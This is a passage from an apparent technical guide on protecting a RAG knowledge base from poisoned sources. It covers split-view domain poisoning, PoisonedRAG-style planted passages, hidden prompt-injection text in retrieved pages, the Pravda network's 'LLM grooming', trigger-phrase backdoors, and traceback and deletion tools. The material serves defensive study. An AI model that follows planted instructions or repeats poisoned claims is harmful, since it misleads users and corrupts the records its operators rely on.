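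A content hash of each original image would stop split-view poisoning if whoever downloads the images checks it. This check would also reject many good images. Of CC3M's 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites had resized, cropped or re-encoded most of the others. A perceptual hash, which stays the same when an image changes slightly, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a harmful image to match it.

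By the 2024 revision of the paper, six of the datasets had published hashes, and the most popular download tool could optionally check them. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared still had none. Two of the oldest already had hashes, though one had added them in a later version. Most tools for downloading these datasets ignored the hashes, so they protected almost nobody.

When a hash no longer matches, a knowledge base with stored copies can keep the old text and examine the new one before deciding, whereas somebody downloading a dataset has no earlier copy to use. The knowledge base is still at risk if its refresh routine accepts the new text. If the Corran Institute let corran.example lapse, a buyer could publish a false annual report there, and the ingester would record the institute as its source. Registration records usually show when a domain was last bought. The software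 can check that date whenever a page changes, and quarantine the new text if the purchase came after the previous fetch. This check will raise some false alarms, since Carlini and colleagues found two domains whose registration had lapsed briefly without a change of owner.

### Tampering inside the store

Some false claims enter the knowledge base without passing through the ingester. *DenialRAG* (2026) lists company wikis, shared documentation and imports from other organisations among the private routes into a RAG store. If the database refuses claims without a fetch record, an attacker who writes to it directly must invent a record or attach the false claim to a genuine one.

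An invented record has no matching entry in the ingester's log, and its hash is missing from that day's timestamped list. A false claim attached to a genuine record will not match the stored copy. But an attacker who can change the record, the copy, the log and the list can make them all agree. This is why the day's hashes should be sent to an outside service, and why the program that writes entries should not have permission to edit the copies.

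### A page that is false from the start

Suppose an obscure website reports that the Corran Institute's director resigned over invented data. The director did not resign. The page hasn't changed since it was published, so a second fetch returns the same hash, and an independent archive holds the same text. A checker that compares the claim with the stored copy will approve it, because the page does support the claim. An auditor can discover the falsehood only by learning more about the publisher or looking for evidence elsewhere.

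A real publisher of this kind is the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which presents itself as a human rights organisation. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Russian paramilitary group Wagner, founded it in 2021, and the EU and the US have sanctioned it. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that the British think tank Demos questioned five language models in three languages about 50 of the foundation's claims. In 16.6% of responses, the model endorsed the claims, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without revealing that a source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected the claims in some way.

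At least some of the models were old or small, and OpenAI replied that its model had been retired and had never powered the public version of ChatGPT. The 30.9% figure is still relevant to a provenance rule because the foundation's name was available as a source, and anybody could have compared it with a list of sanctioned organisations. A source field would record the name correctly but would not flag it unless a program or a person made that comparison.

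### Poisoned documents in RAG stores

For a planted document to change a RAG system's answer, the search program must rank it among the few passages closest to the question, and the language model must accept what it contains. *PoisonedRAG*, by Zou and colleagues (2024), used test passages with two parts, one to match the question and one to supply the false answer. With five such passages per question in a store of millions of texts, the system gave the false answer to about 90% of the chosen questions.

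Later attacks have needed fewer documents and less inside knowledge. *DenialRAG* reports that a single planted document can be enough to produce the attacker's chosen wrong answer. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to August 2026, describes several attacks from 2025 and 2026 that work without access to the search program's code. Some use natural-looking documents that contain a complete chain of evidence and signs of authority. Another attack uses a small set of texts to affect many different questions, but it requires full access to the search program.

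Tran and colleagues also give reasons for caution about these results. Many of the attacks assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the search program or the language model, so their success against a private system is uncertain. Texts designed to rank highly often read unnaturally, which makes them easier to detect. Systems that first turn documents into a graph of related facts resisted attacks better, until researchers designed new ones for them.

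RobustRAG is the defence in the survey closest to a provenance rule. It has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, which limits the influence of any single document. If four passages give 140 staff and one gives 14, the combined answer is 140. If an attacker has planted three copies of the false passage among the five, the combined answer is 14. Grouping passages by the "origin" field before combining the answers would count the three copies once, but only if a person or program had recognised them as copies.

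Other defences flag passages with improbable wording, or discard those that contradict what the language model learned in training. The wording check will miss a fluent forgery. The comparison with training would also reject genuine news, such as the appointment of a director in 2026 if the model was trained in 2025.

Planted documents can also contain instructions to the model instead of false statements. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes how such text can override the user's request, because the program gives the model the retrieved document and the developer's instructions together. The instructions may be invisible in a browser, such as white text on a white page. An auditor who opens the URL then sees nothing wrong, but the original HTML in the stored copy still contains the instructions.

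An instruction of this kind can also corrupt the record. If the extraction model reads ten documents in one request, one of them could contain an instruction to attribute a false claim to another. The code that checks record numbers would accept the result, since both documents were in the request. Sending documents from unfamiliar sources one at a time prevents this, because the code then accepts only one record number.

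### Sites that publish for machines

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites in dozens of languages, unrelated to the Soviet newspaper except in name. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the French agency Viginum exposed it in February 2024 as a coordinated system of more than 190 sites, and the network published over 3.6 million articles that year. The sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), and write almost nothing themselves.

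Few people seem to read the sites. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, found them so awkward to use that it concluded the articles were meant for software, a tactic it called "LLM grooming". According to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, a reporter at the German broadcaster NDR reached a similar conclusion about the German edition. That edition had published more than 800,000 articles in three years, and 80% of its sources were Telegram channels.

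The network's material has reached places where machines collect text. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, found the network's sites among Wikipedia's references. DFRLab later searched Common Crawl, a major source of training data, and reported in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) that the English-language site had 37 archived pages there in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site makes its pages easy to collect by giving crawlers a full list of them.

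A model doesn't necessarily learn everything in an archive. DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B, an older Meta model, the opening sentence of a 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT, and the model completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the same test recovered nothing from a different Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. Most Pravda articles are newer than the model, so DFRLab couldn't test them. Its forecast that they will "almost certainly" skew future models is therefore a plausible guess.

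DFRLab also cites October 2025 research by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which 250 planted documents were enough to make a model with 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Teaching a model a false fact that thousands of other pages contradict is a different task and may well take more documents.

### How much effect the networks have

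The dispute began in March 2025, when NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten chatbots had repeated the Pravda network's false claims in about a third of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* objects that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of questions, and that it counted some answers in which the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation. The paper also reports an April 2025 test in which four chatbots gave 416 responses to 13 prompts. Only 5% of the responses supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site.

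Nearly all of those citations came from narrow questions that hardly any other site covered. The researchers therefore blame "data voids", topics with little reliable information, more than deliberate manipulation. Their study was small, and the two explanations overlap, since someone who invents an event also creates a topic that no reliable source has covered.

Later tests used different kinds of questions. ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, looked for any material attributed to the Russian state in answers to 300 queries. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard based 30 questions on recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) chose claims with little or no mainstream coverage and put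 them to Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large.

| Test | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False claims from the Pravda network | About 33% of answers repeated them |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | A mixture of well-known and obscure claims | 5% of answers supported them |
| ISD | 300 queries in five languages | 18% of answers contained Russian state-attributed material |
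| NPR, July 2026 | 30 questions on false stories that NewsGuard had checked | Chatbots debunked about 75% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | About 70% of answers repeated them |

These percentages measure different things, and an answer can repeat a claim in order to question it. Of the answers that repeated the claim in GDI's test, 28% of Claude's and 48% of Mistral's presented it as true. The pattern still fits the data-void explanation fairly well, since the chatbots did well on stories that fact-checkers had already covered and badly on stories that nobody else had written about.

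The number of people who see such answers is much less certain. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that users in the EU receive at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine a month. The estimate multiplies survey figures on chatbot use for news by Google search trends and further rates, so an error in any of them carries through to the total. In NDR's test, chatbots named a Pravda site as a source for only 2 of 30 queries.

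For a knowledge base operator, the motive behind a page matters less than the lack of other pages on the subject. An entry on a minor official or a small town may rest on the only article the ingester could find. The ingester may also create data voids, because reputable news sites often block AI crawlers while the Pravda sites allow them. Before accepting a surprising claim from an unfamiliar site, the operator should check the log for refused fetches on the same subject. A person may be able to read the blocked article in an ordinary browser.

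### Approved lists and blocklists

A blocklist rejects the sources it names and accepts all others. It is easy to apply, since code only has to compare the domain in the final URL with the list. *TildeOpen LLM* describes removing all domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from the model's training data. Learning of a bad domain late is less of a problem for a knowledge base, because the operator can still block it from then on, while a developer who has already trained a model on its pages can't easily take them out.

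GDI tested a blocklist of 191 sites on Claude. The blocked sites appeared in 30 of 34 answers without the list and in only one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed, at 10 and 13 of the 34, a difference too small to show an effect in either direction. A source filter can only block the sites on its list, and the false claims apparently reached the answers in other ways.

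NewsGuard had predicted this problem for the Pravda network. In a passage quoted in Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*, it warns that new domains appear continually and that the outlets the network copies carry the same falsehoods. NewsGuard has since announced, in *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025), that two data filters can "completely" protect models. The company's business is rating sources, and GDI's result is a good reason to doubt "completely".

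An approved list instead refuses every source that isn't on it, including new domains. This is much harder to evade, but approved sites can still carry planted material, as Wikipedia's references to Pravda sites show. The list also keeps out the local newspaper that reported the cost of the Corran Institute's laboratory, along with most blogs, small charities and new research groups. Sources in smaller languages are probably affected most, because the people who write these lists are less likely to know them.

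### Reputation scores

A reputation score is less strict than a list. The software scores each source and gives priority to those with higher scores, so an unknown site can still contribute where nothing better exists. Tran and colleagues describe RAGRank, which adds a measure of each source's authority to the search ranking. Another system, AuthGR, uses a model to assess a page from its text and a screenshot, including its design and density of advertisements.

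A site's appearance is a poor guide to its reliability when somebody is deliberately imitating a respectable site. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) cites the Doppelganger operation, which created more than 700 fake news websites in the style of real media. A score based on a page's content would favour many of these fakes and mark down an honest charity with a badly designed website.

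Most new sources are honest, so even a filter with a low error rate can wrongly reject many small sources. Suppose the Corran ingester encounters 1,000 new domains in a year, 50 of which carry planted material. A filter that rejects 90% of the planted sites and 10% of the honest ones will refuse 45 planted sites and 95 honest ones, and still admit five planted ones. More than two-thirds of its rejections would be mistakes. An operator who quarantines these sites instead of refusing them can recover most of the honest ones, but somebody has to review 140 domains.

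### Agreement among independent sources

The software can also accept a claim only after several sources support it. Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers might similarly trust a picture and its caption as training data only if they appear together on many websites. An attacker would then have to poison many sites instead of one.

Unfortunately, websites are cheap to set up. Miller, in *AI Manipulation*, reports that the models in the Demos test cited the Foundation to Battle Injustice's material through 437 different links, spread across a network of sites that support one another. Lautman, in *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies*, summarises Bloomberg's reporting on leaked Russian plans for imitation Wikipedias, false think tanks and more than 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany. The plans may exaggerate what the contractors could deliver, but an operation on that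 scale would easily satisfy a rule that counts URLs. The software has to count origins instead, which depends on recognising copied text.

Strict agreement would also remove much of what makes a knowledge base useful. Only the Corran Institute counts the institute's staff, so every page that gives the figure as 140 relies on its annual report. A rule requiring two independent origins would reject that figure, even though nobody has a better one. It would also reject the newspaper's report about the laboratory, at least until a rival paper investigated.

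Matching the rule to the harm that a false claim could do is more practical. An organisation's own report is enough for its staff count or address. An accusation against a named person should require two origins that the operator has identified, or a decision by a person who has read the source. The operator can quarantine new domains until somebody has looked at them, and limit how many claims one domain may add in a week. The limit briefly delays honest newcomers but prevents a new network from filling hundreds of entries before anybody notices.

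### Forged publishers

All these defences fail if the source field is wrong. The publisher's name and the publication date usually come from the page, and its author can print any publisher's name there. The ingester produces the URL, retrieval date and hash itself, so the author can't falsify those just by putting false values on the page.

NPR's test included a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI attributed it to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Pro-Russian sites had spread a video that imitated the magazine's style. The chatbot said only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. A source field filled in from the video would have read "Le Point" and passed a check against any list of approved sources that included the magazine.

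The remedy is to take the source from the domain, not from the page. The operator keeps a table of the domains each publisher uses, and code looks up the final URL's domain in it. A page that shows the magazine's logo but is hosted at a domain not in the table then gets the source "unknown". The comparison must cover the whole domain, because imitators choose addresses that differ from the real one by a letter or an ending. Genuine articles on other companies' platforms will also be marked "unknown", and a person will have to handle those.

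Some genuine publishers print stories that originated elsewhere. The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation* describes the Russian operation Storm-1516, in which a false witness tells a story on video, small blogs and Telegram channels repeat it, and careless Western outlets then pick it up. By that stage, nothing on the page connects the story with the people who made it. A record that names the last outlet is accurate and will pass the domain check. Only the "origin" field could show the connection, after somebody has traced the story back.

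### Forged dates

Publication dates are even easier to change than names, and website owners have a commercial reason to change them. Search engines often rank pages higher when they look recently updated, so some owners fix a comma and let the "last updated" date change to the current date.

Language models favour recent dates too. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) had seven models rank 100 passages for each of 129 search queries. They then put an invented publication date in front of each passage, running year by year from 1926 for the top-ranked passage to 2025 for the last, and had the models rank the passages again. If the models had ignored the dates, the order would have stayed much the same.

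All seven models moved passages with newer dates up the list. The average passage moved between 1.8 and 5.3 places, depending on the model and the set of queries, but one moved by 95. The top ten passages became up to 4.8 years newer on average. Completely reversing the list would have made the top ten 90 years newer, so relevance still counted for far more than the date. When four of the models chose between two passages that people had judged equally relevant, adding an old date to the preferred passage and a new date to the other reversed up to 25% of choices on average. The models Fang and colleagues used are now old, and the larger ones were less affected, so current models may have a weaker preference for newer dates.

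The refresh rules make the problem worse if the operator applies them without regard to the source. A program that always keeps the figure with the latest applicable date correctly replaces the Corran Institute's 2023 staff count with its 2025 one. But it would also replace the 140 with a figure of 14 from an unknown site if that page gave the applicable date as November 2026. The software should replace a figure automatically only when the newer one comes from the same source or one the operator trusts at least as much. Somebody should review any other new figure before it replaces the old one.

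An operator can also use dates that the page's author doesn't control. The ingester's first retrieval date shows that a page existed by then, and so does the earliest copy in a public archive. If a page claims to date from 2019 but its domain was first registered in 2026, somebody should find out why. If the printed date has changed to today's but the rest of the text matches the stored copy, the software can ignore the new date. When a model ranks passages for a question that doesn't depend on time, the program can leave publication dates out of the model's input. For a question about the present, the model needs the dates, and the operator has to accept some risk that one of them is false.

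## Finding and removing everything that came from a bad source

An operator who discovers one forged page still has to find everything else in the knowledge base that came from the same source. Suppose that in September 2026 the operator of the Corran knowledge base learns that larkfield.example, once the site of a regional science magazine, was sold on 1 May. The new owner publishes invented stories under the old name. The knowledge base holds 40 pages from the domain, which support 260 claims. The ingester fetched 14 of those pages after the sale, and those 14 support 90 of the claims.

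### Withdrawing one domain's claims

The operator first blocks the domain and quarantines the 90 claims, so the search program can't return them while somebody checks them. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends quarantining material and saving its lineage before deleting anything, because a hasty repair can erase the evidence needed to reconstruct what happened.

The next step is to determine when the source was bad. The registration record gives the date of the sale, but an intruder may have altered the site earlier, so somebody should also check the last copies from April. If the domain later returns to its old owner, the period also has an end date.

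The program then selects every fetch record from that period with the domain in its final URL or its redirects. Matching only the requested URL would miss pages that the ingester reached through a newsletter's tracking link. The program follows the links from the 14 records to the 90 claims, and from the claims to the entries that use them.

Many of the 90 claims also rest on other sources. The program strikes out the 14 pages and checks whether each claim still has a complete group of links, as with the provenance polynomials. A person then checks that the remaining source supports the claim and didn't copy it from Larkfield. 55 claims have independent support and stay, without their link to the bad page. The other 35 are removed. Some of them are probably true, since a new owner who wants to look respectable will reprint real news. It is worth looking for another source for the important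 ones.

Two repairs are easy to forget. If a withdrawn claim had replaced an older one, the operator has to restore the older one. For example, if a Larkfield story had changed the Corran Institute's staff count from 140 to 14, removing the 14 would leave no figure. The 170 claims from before the sale have sound stored copies, but their public links now lead to the new owner's site and should point to an archived copy instead. Any recheck of those addresses since May compared the claims with the new owner's pages, so the operator should discard its verdict and restore the previous check date.

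### Following the lineage past the first step

Deleting a bad source's claims is not enough if overviews and summaries still repeat them. Choudhary (2026), in *Keep Your Receipts*, had a language model build a graph of facts from 300 cancer-research abstracts, 61 from papers that had been retracted. Deleting only the facts taken directly from the retracted papers lowered the share of test searches that returned invalid material from 32.2% to 28.0%. Most of the invalid material was in summaries and in links that the software had inferred.

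As the model wrote each item, it had also listed the evidence for it, in alternative sets that were each supposed to be enough. Using these lists, a program cleaned the graph in milliseconds, and the share of affected searches fell to 0.8%. But the lists for summaries were often wrong. In four of the six cases the test could settle, the list would have kept a summary that the model no longer produced without the retracted papers. Deleting every summary that drew on a retracted paper brought the share down to 0.4%. Asking for evidence sentence by sentence also made the lists much more accurate. The test relied on the model itself to judge what it would still have written, so a fact from its training data could pass without any surviving source.

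It is better to rewrite only the affected entries, from the surviving claims, than to rebuild the whole knowledge base from clean copies. Choudhary found that two builds from the same 300 abstracts differed in 29,475 items, while leaving out the retracted papers changed only 6,248. After a full rebuild, an operator couldn't tell which changes came from the removal and would have to audit everything again.

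*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a message is deleted but a summary of it survives. The researchers gave a program with a long-term memory a secret code, let it save a summary that repeated the code, and deleted the original message. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small, old model, a single direct question recovered the code in about two-thirds of cases. Programs that had never received the code never produced it. When the researchers also removed or rebuilt every summary that drew on the deleted message, recovery fell to zero. However, they had complete records of which summary used which message, and few working systems can match that.

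Copies can also remain in places that the lineage doesn't cover. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists conversation logs, search indexes and shared stores as places from which removed material can reappear. *LEDGER* (2026) describes a memory system whose deletion function does not reach earlier snapshots, cached answers or run logs. An operator who restores last month's backup would bring back all 35 claims, unless the restore procedure ends by reapplying every withdrawal made since the backup.

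A cleanup can also remove too much. In *MemSecBench* (2026), a test of poisoned memories in AI agents, repairs removed the threat in 86.3% of cases but kept the harmless memories intact in only 62.5%. They did both in 56.1%.

Removing entries by source seems to be the best available method. *memorywire* (2026) reports a test of seven clean-up procedures on a store with 30 planted entries. Purging everything from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64 on a scale where doing nothing and wiping the store both score zero. Detectors that looked for suspicious wording scored 0.036. No procedure short of wiping the store could remove instructions embedded in an otherwise genuine entry from a trusted source, so the recovery tool sends such entries to a person. The system's developer also wrote the benchmark, and the test was small, but the gap between the two methods is wide.

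Finally, the operator records what was done. Following the items that *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* lists for a deletion report, the record for Larkfield could look like this:

```
incident_id:    I-0007
reason:         domain sold 2026-05-01, new owner publishes inventions
selected:       final URL or redirect on larkfield.example,
                retrieved_at from 2026-05-01
pages:          14 quarantined, 26 kept
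claims:         35 withdrawn, 55 kept on other support
entries:        31 rewritten, including 4 overviews
also_checked:   search index, answer cache
not_reached:    backup of 1 September, one partner's copy
test:           40 questions on withdrawn claims, 0 repeated them
```

The line for places that the operator couldn't reach is the one most likely to matter later.

### How the work grows when a field is missing

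At three minutes a claim, checking the 90 claims takes four and a half hours. The table shows how much longer it takes when the record is incomplete. The uncertain-date example assumes that the sale took place between 1 March and 1 May, and that the ingester fetched nine more pages, supporting 60 claims, in those two months.

| What the operator knows | Claims to check | Time |
|---|---|---|
| URL, retrieval date and date of sale | 90 | 4.5 hours |
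| URL and retrieval date, but only a range for the sale | 150 | 7.5 hours |
| URL and date of sale, but no retrieval dates | 260 | 13 hours |
| No URLs | 10,000 | 500 hours |

An uncertain date can often be narrowed. If a stored copy of a page from 20 March matches a public archive's copy from the previous year, at least that page was still genuine. A false page from 4 April shows that the false content had begun to appear by then. A genuine-looking page from 10 April proves little, because the new owner may have left most of the old site in place.

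Without retrieval dates, the operator can't separate the 170 good claims from the 90 suspect ones, and an impatient operator will delete all 260. The files' timestamps may help, unless somebody has moved the files or restored them from a backup.

The last row is the worst case. If the source field is intact, the operator can search for the magazine's name, but this misses pages the new owner published under other names. A text search of the stored copies may also find the domain in links and footers. If neither search produces a reliable list, somebody has to check all 10,000 claims, and most operators would give up long before the end.

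### Starting from a wrong answer

Often nobody suspects a source until a reader complains. Suppose a RAG program uses the knowledge base to answer a question and wrongly says that the Corran Institute has 14 staff. Somebody has to find the text behind that answer among thousands or millions of passages.

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGForensics as the first system for this task. The system starts with the question and the wrong answer, runs the search again, and retrieves the five closest passages. A language model judges whether each passage would lead a reader to the wrong answer, regardless of whether that answer is true. The system sets aside the passages that would and repeats the search until it has found five harmless ones.

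The researchers planted five false passages for each question in three large collections and traced 50 wrong answers for each combination of collection and attack. RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of the planted passages and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the harmless ones it examined. It did nearly as well when attackers disguised the planted text by adding the correct answer. After removal, the false answer came back in 0% to 12% of cases, but the program gave the right answer in only 40% to 84%, because removing false passages doesn't add the correct information. Adding a passage with the correct answer raised this to at least 96%.

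The method depends on honest error reports. The model does not check whether the reported answer is true, so someone who falsely reported "140 staff" as an error could get the genuine passages flagged. The method also works only when the attacker wanted one particular answer. If the planted texts produce random errors, the wrong answer gives the model too little information to identify those texts.

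Planted passages can also rank just below the first five and move up once those are removed. RAGOrigin, the system in *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025), therefore works down the ranking in batches of five. It has the model answer from each batch alone and stops when half of the batches do not produce the wrong answer. It then scores all the passages it has collected and splits them into a suspicious group and a harmless one.

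RAGCharacter, from Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, looks for the exact words. This is useful when a long, otherwise sound passage contains one planted phrase. It works from a log of the original prompt and tests what happens when parts of it are missing:

1. It blanks out the wrong answer in the highest-ranked passage that contains it, and runs the model again. If the answer changes, the search is over.
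2. Otherwise it blanks out up to five passages, one at a time, and picks the one whose absence weakens the wrong answer most.
3. Inside that passage it tries up to five sentences, then up to twelve shorter phrases.
4. It halves the best phrase up to six times, as long as the wrong answer stays away.

If the wrong answer persists, the program repeats the search up to twice more. An easy case needs one extra model call, while the stated limits allow roughly 100 for a hard one. Cui and Liu give no running times.

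The tests of RAGCharacter covered five attacks, six models and two collections. Averaged over the models, its character-level F1 score, which measures overlap with the planted text, was 0.86 to 0.98 on the easier collection and 0.69 to 0.96 on the harder one. Up to 23% of the characters it marked were harmless. Methods that flag whole passages marked far more harmless text, which is unavoidable when the planted part is short. The comparison somewhat favours RAGCharacter, because RAGCharacter uses the wrong answer as a clue and most of the planted texts stated that answer outright.

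The newest of the six models, GPT-5-mini, declined to answer 88% to 97% of the poisoned questions. Declining is safer than repeating a falsehood, but it leaves no wrong answer to trace, and the operator may notice only that the system no longer answers a question.

### Screening before the answer

TRACE, described by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, checks for signs of poisoning before anyone has complained. It measures how strongly each word in the five retrieved passages pushes the model towards beginning an answer. It takes the most influential words from each passage, leaving out punctuation, very common words and words from the question, and keeps those that recur in several passages. It then repeats the measurement with each of these words as the expected answer, and raises an alarm if the same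 influential words turn up across passages again. These words often reveal the answer the attacker wanted.

TRACE needs access to the model's internal calculations, so it can't run on a model available only through a company's interface. In tests on six small open models and the PoisonedRAG attack, with five planted passages per question, its most sensitive setting detected over 90% of attacks in nearly all cases. A different setting kept false alarms below 10% overall. On a compromise setting, three of the models averaged 88% detection and 13% false alarms.

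A false-alarm rate of 13% is a problem when attacks are rare. If 10 of 10,000 questions retrieve planted passages, TRACE would catch about nine of them and raise around 1,300 false alarms. Chen and colleagues therefore present TRACE as a first screening step. The false-alarm rate rose to 39% when at least three honest passages agreed on the answer, although that test had only 17 sets of passages. This matters because the operator of a well-kept knowledge base is trying to collect honest passages that agree. TRACE may also miss a single planted page.

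TRACE took 1 to 9 seconds per question, depending on the model. Chen and colleagues ran RAGForensics on three of the same models, where it took 5 to 17 seconds and detected 85% to 99% of attacks. Either is fast enough for occasional complaints, but running even the faster one before every answer would probably annoy readers.

### What the record adds, and what the logs must hold

All these systems deal with one question at a time, so removing the passage they identify fixes the answer about the Corran Institute's staff but leaves every other Larkfield story in place. With a provenance record, the operator can trace the passage to its claim, and the claim to a page that the ingester fetched from larkfield.example on 12 May. From that one complaint, the operator can then find all 14 Larkfield pages.

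Before withdrawing anything, the operator should open the stored copy. If the figure there is 140 staff, the error came from the extraction model, not the source, and the operator should select the claims to withdraw by model version instead of by domain. None of these systems can distinguish a source error from an extraction error, because they check only the passage that the RAG program used, and in a machine-maintained knowledge base a model wrote that passage.

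RAGForensics needs only the question and the wrong answer, but it searches the knowledge base as it is now. If the entry has changed since the complaint, the search may return different passages. RAGCharacter needs the answer, the full prompt as the model received it, and the retrieved passages in order, with their positions in the prompt. An operator should also log the time, the model's version and the record numbers behind each passage. At five passages of 2,000 characters each, this comes to about 10 kilobytes a question, or under 4 gigabytes a year for 1,000 questions a day. The log contains whatever readers typed, so it needs restricted access and a deletion date.

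Ordinary program logs usually lack these details. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes an incident in GPT-Researcher, a program that writes research reports. Its log listed the research plan, the web pages it had visited and its requests to the language model. An analyst could work out that the false information came from the knowledge base, but not from which file. The program's code still had 1,518 places where outside text might have entered, and inspecting them by hand would have taken hours. The researchers' tool found where the text had entered in all eight incidents they studied. Even then, the analyst can name the poisoned file only if the program logged what it loaded at that point.

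### What nobody can recall

The operator controls only its own store. Other sites may have copied the 35 claims, and a partner may have downloaded the whole database in July. Publishing a list of withdrawn claims, with their numbers and dates, helps anyone who kept the claim numbers, but not a blogger who copied a sentence. To stop withdrawn claims from coming back through circular sourcing, the operator should keep them on a list that the software compares with new material.

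The operator also cannot retract answers that readers have already received. With a good log, the operator can find every answer that used one of the 35 claims and write to readers who have accounts, but cannot notify anonymous readers or anyone they passed the answer on to.

A model trained on the material is even harder to correct. The surest remedy is to retrain it from the start without the false pages, but this is extremely expensive for a large model, and few developers would do it for 35 claims. Splitting the training data among several smaller models reduces the cost, because only the models that received the bad pages need retraining. Machine unlearning methods instead adjust the finished model so that it stops repeating the material. They are much cheaper, but researchers have recovered supposedly deleted facts from such models, for instance by rewording the question. Saleh and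 colleagues cite this work as a reason to test a deletion by trying to extract the information afterwards. The practical course for a knowledge base operator is to tell the developer what was false and when it was online, and to correct the store that the model consults.

### Deleting or marking

Deleting the 14 pages would remove the evidence along with the falsehoods. If Larkfield's owner later denied having published a story, the operator could no longer show the stored copy. No one could check whether the operator had withdrawn the right claims, or restore them if the date of the sale turned out to be wrong. *memorywire* makes its purges reversible by default for similar reasons. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running AI agents and their memories, found a way to undo changes in only 27 of 435 works.

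Marking withdrawn material keeps the evidence but, like flagging unsourced entries, works only if every program handles the mark correctly. Moving the material to a separate, quarantined store is safer.

Some material must be deleted completely, such as personal data that somebody has a right to have erased, or files that are illegal to keep. *Always-On Agents* calls the conflict between deletion and provenance the defining structural problem, since a complete history requires that nothing be deleted. The usual compromise is a tombstone, a record that an item was deleted, without the item itself. *LEDGER* leaves one for each deleted item. For a web page, the fetch record can serve as the tombstone.

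If a tombstone doesn't keep the deleted content, it can't be used to detect the same claim when it returns. Saleh and colleagues tested a filter that keeps a keyed hash of the deleted value, which only someone with the secret key can compute. An ordinary hash would be unsafe for a short value such as a telephone number, because anybody could hash every possible number until one matched. The filter stopped the exact value from entering the memory again, but by design it lets through a paraphrase or even the same value with different capitalisation. An operator who has to delete a claim completely therefore still needs a person to recognise reworded versions.
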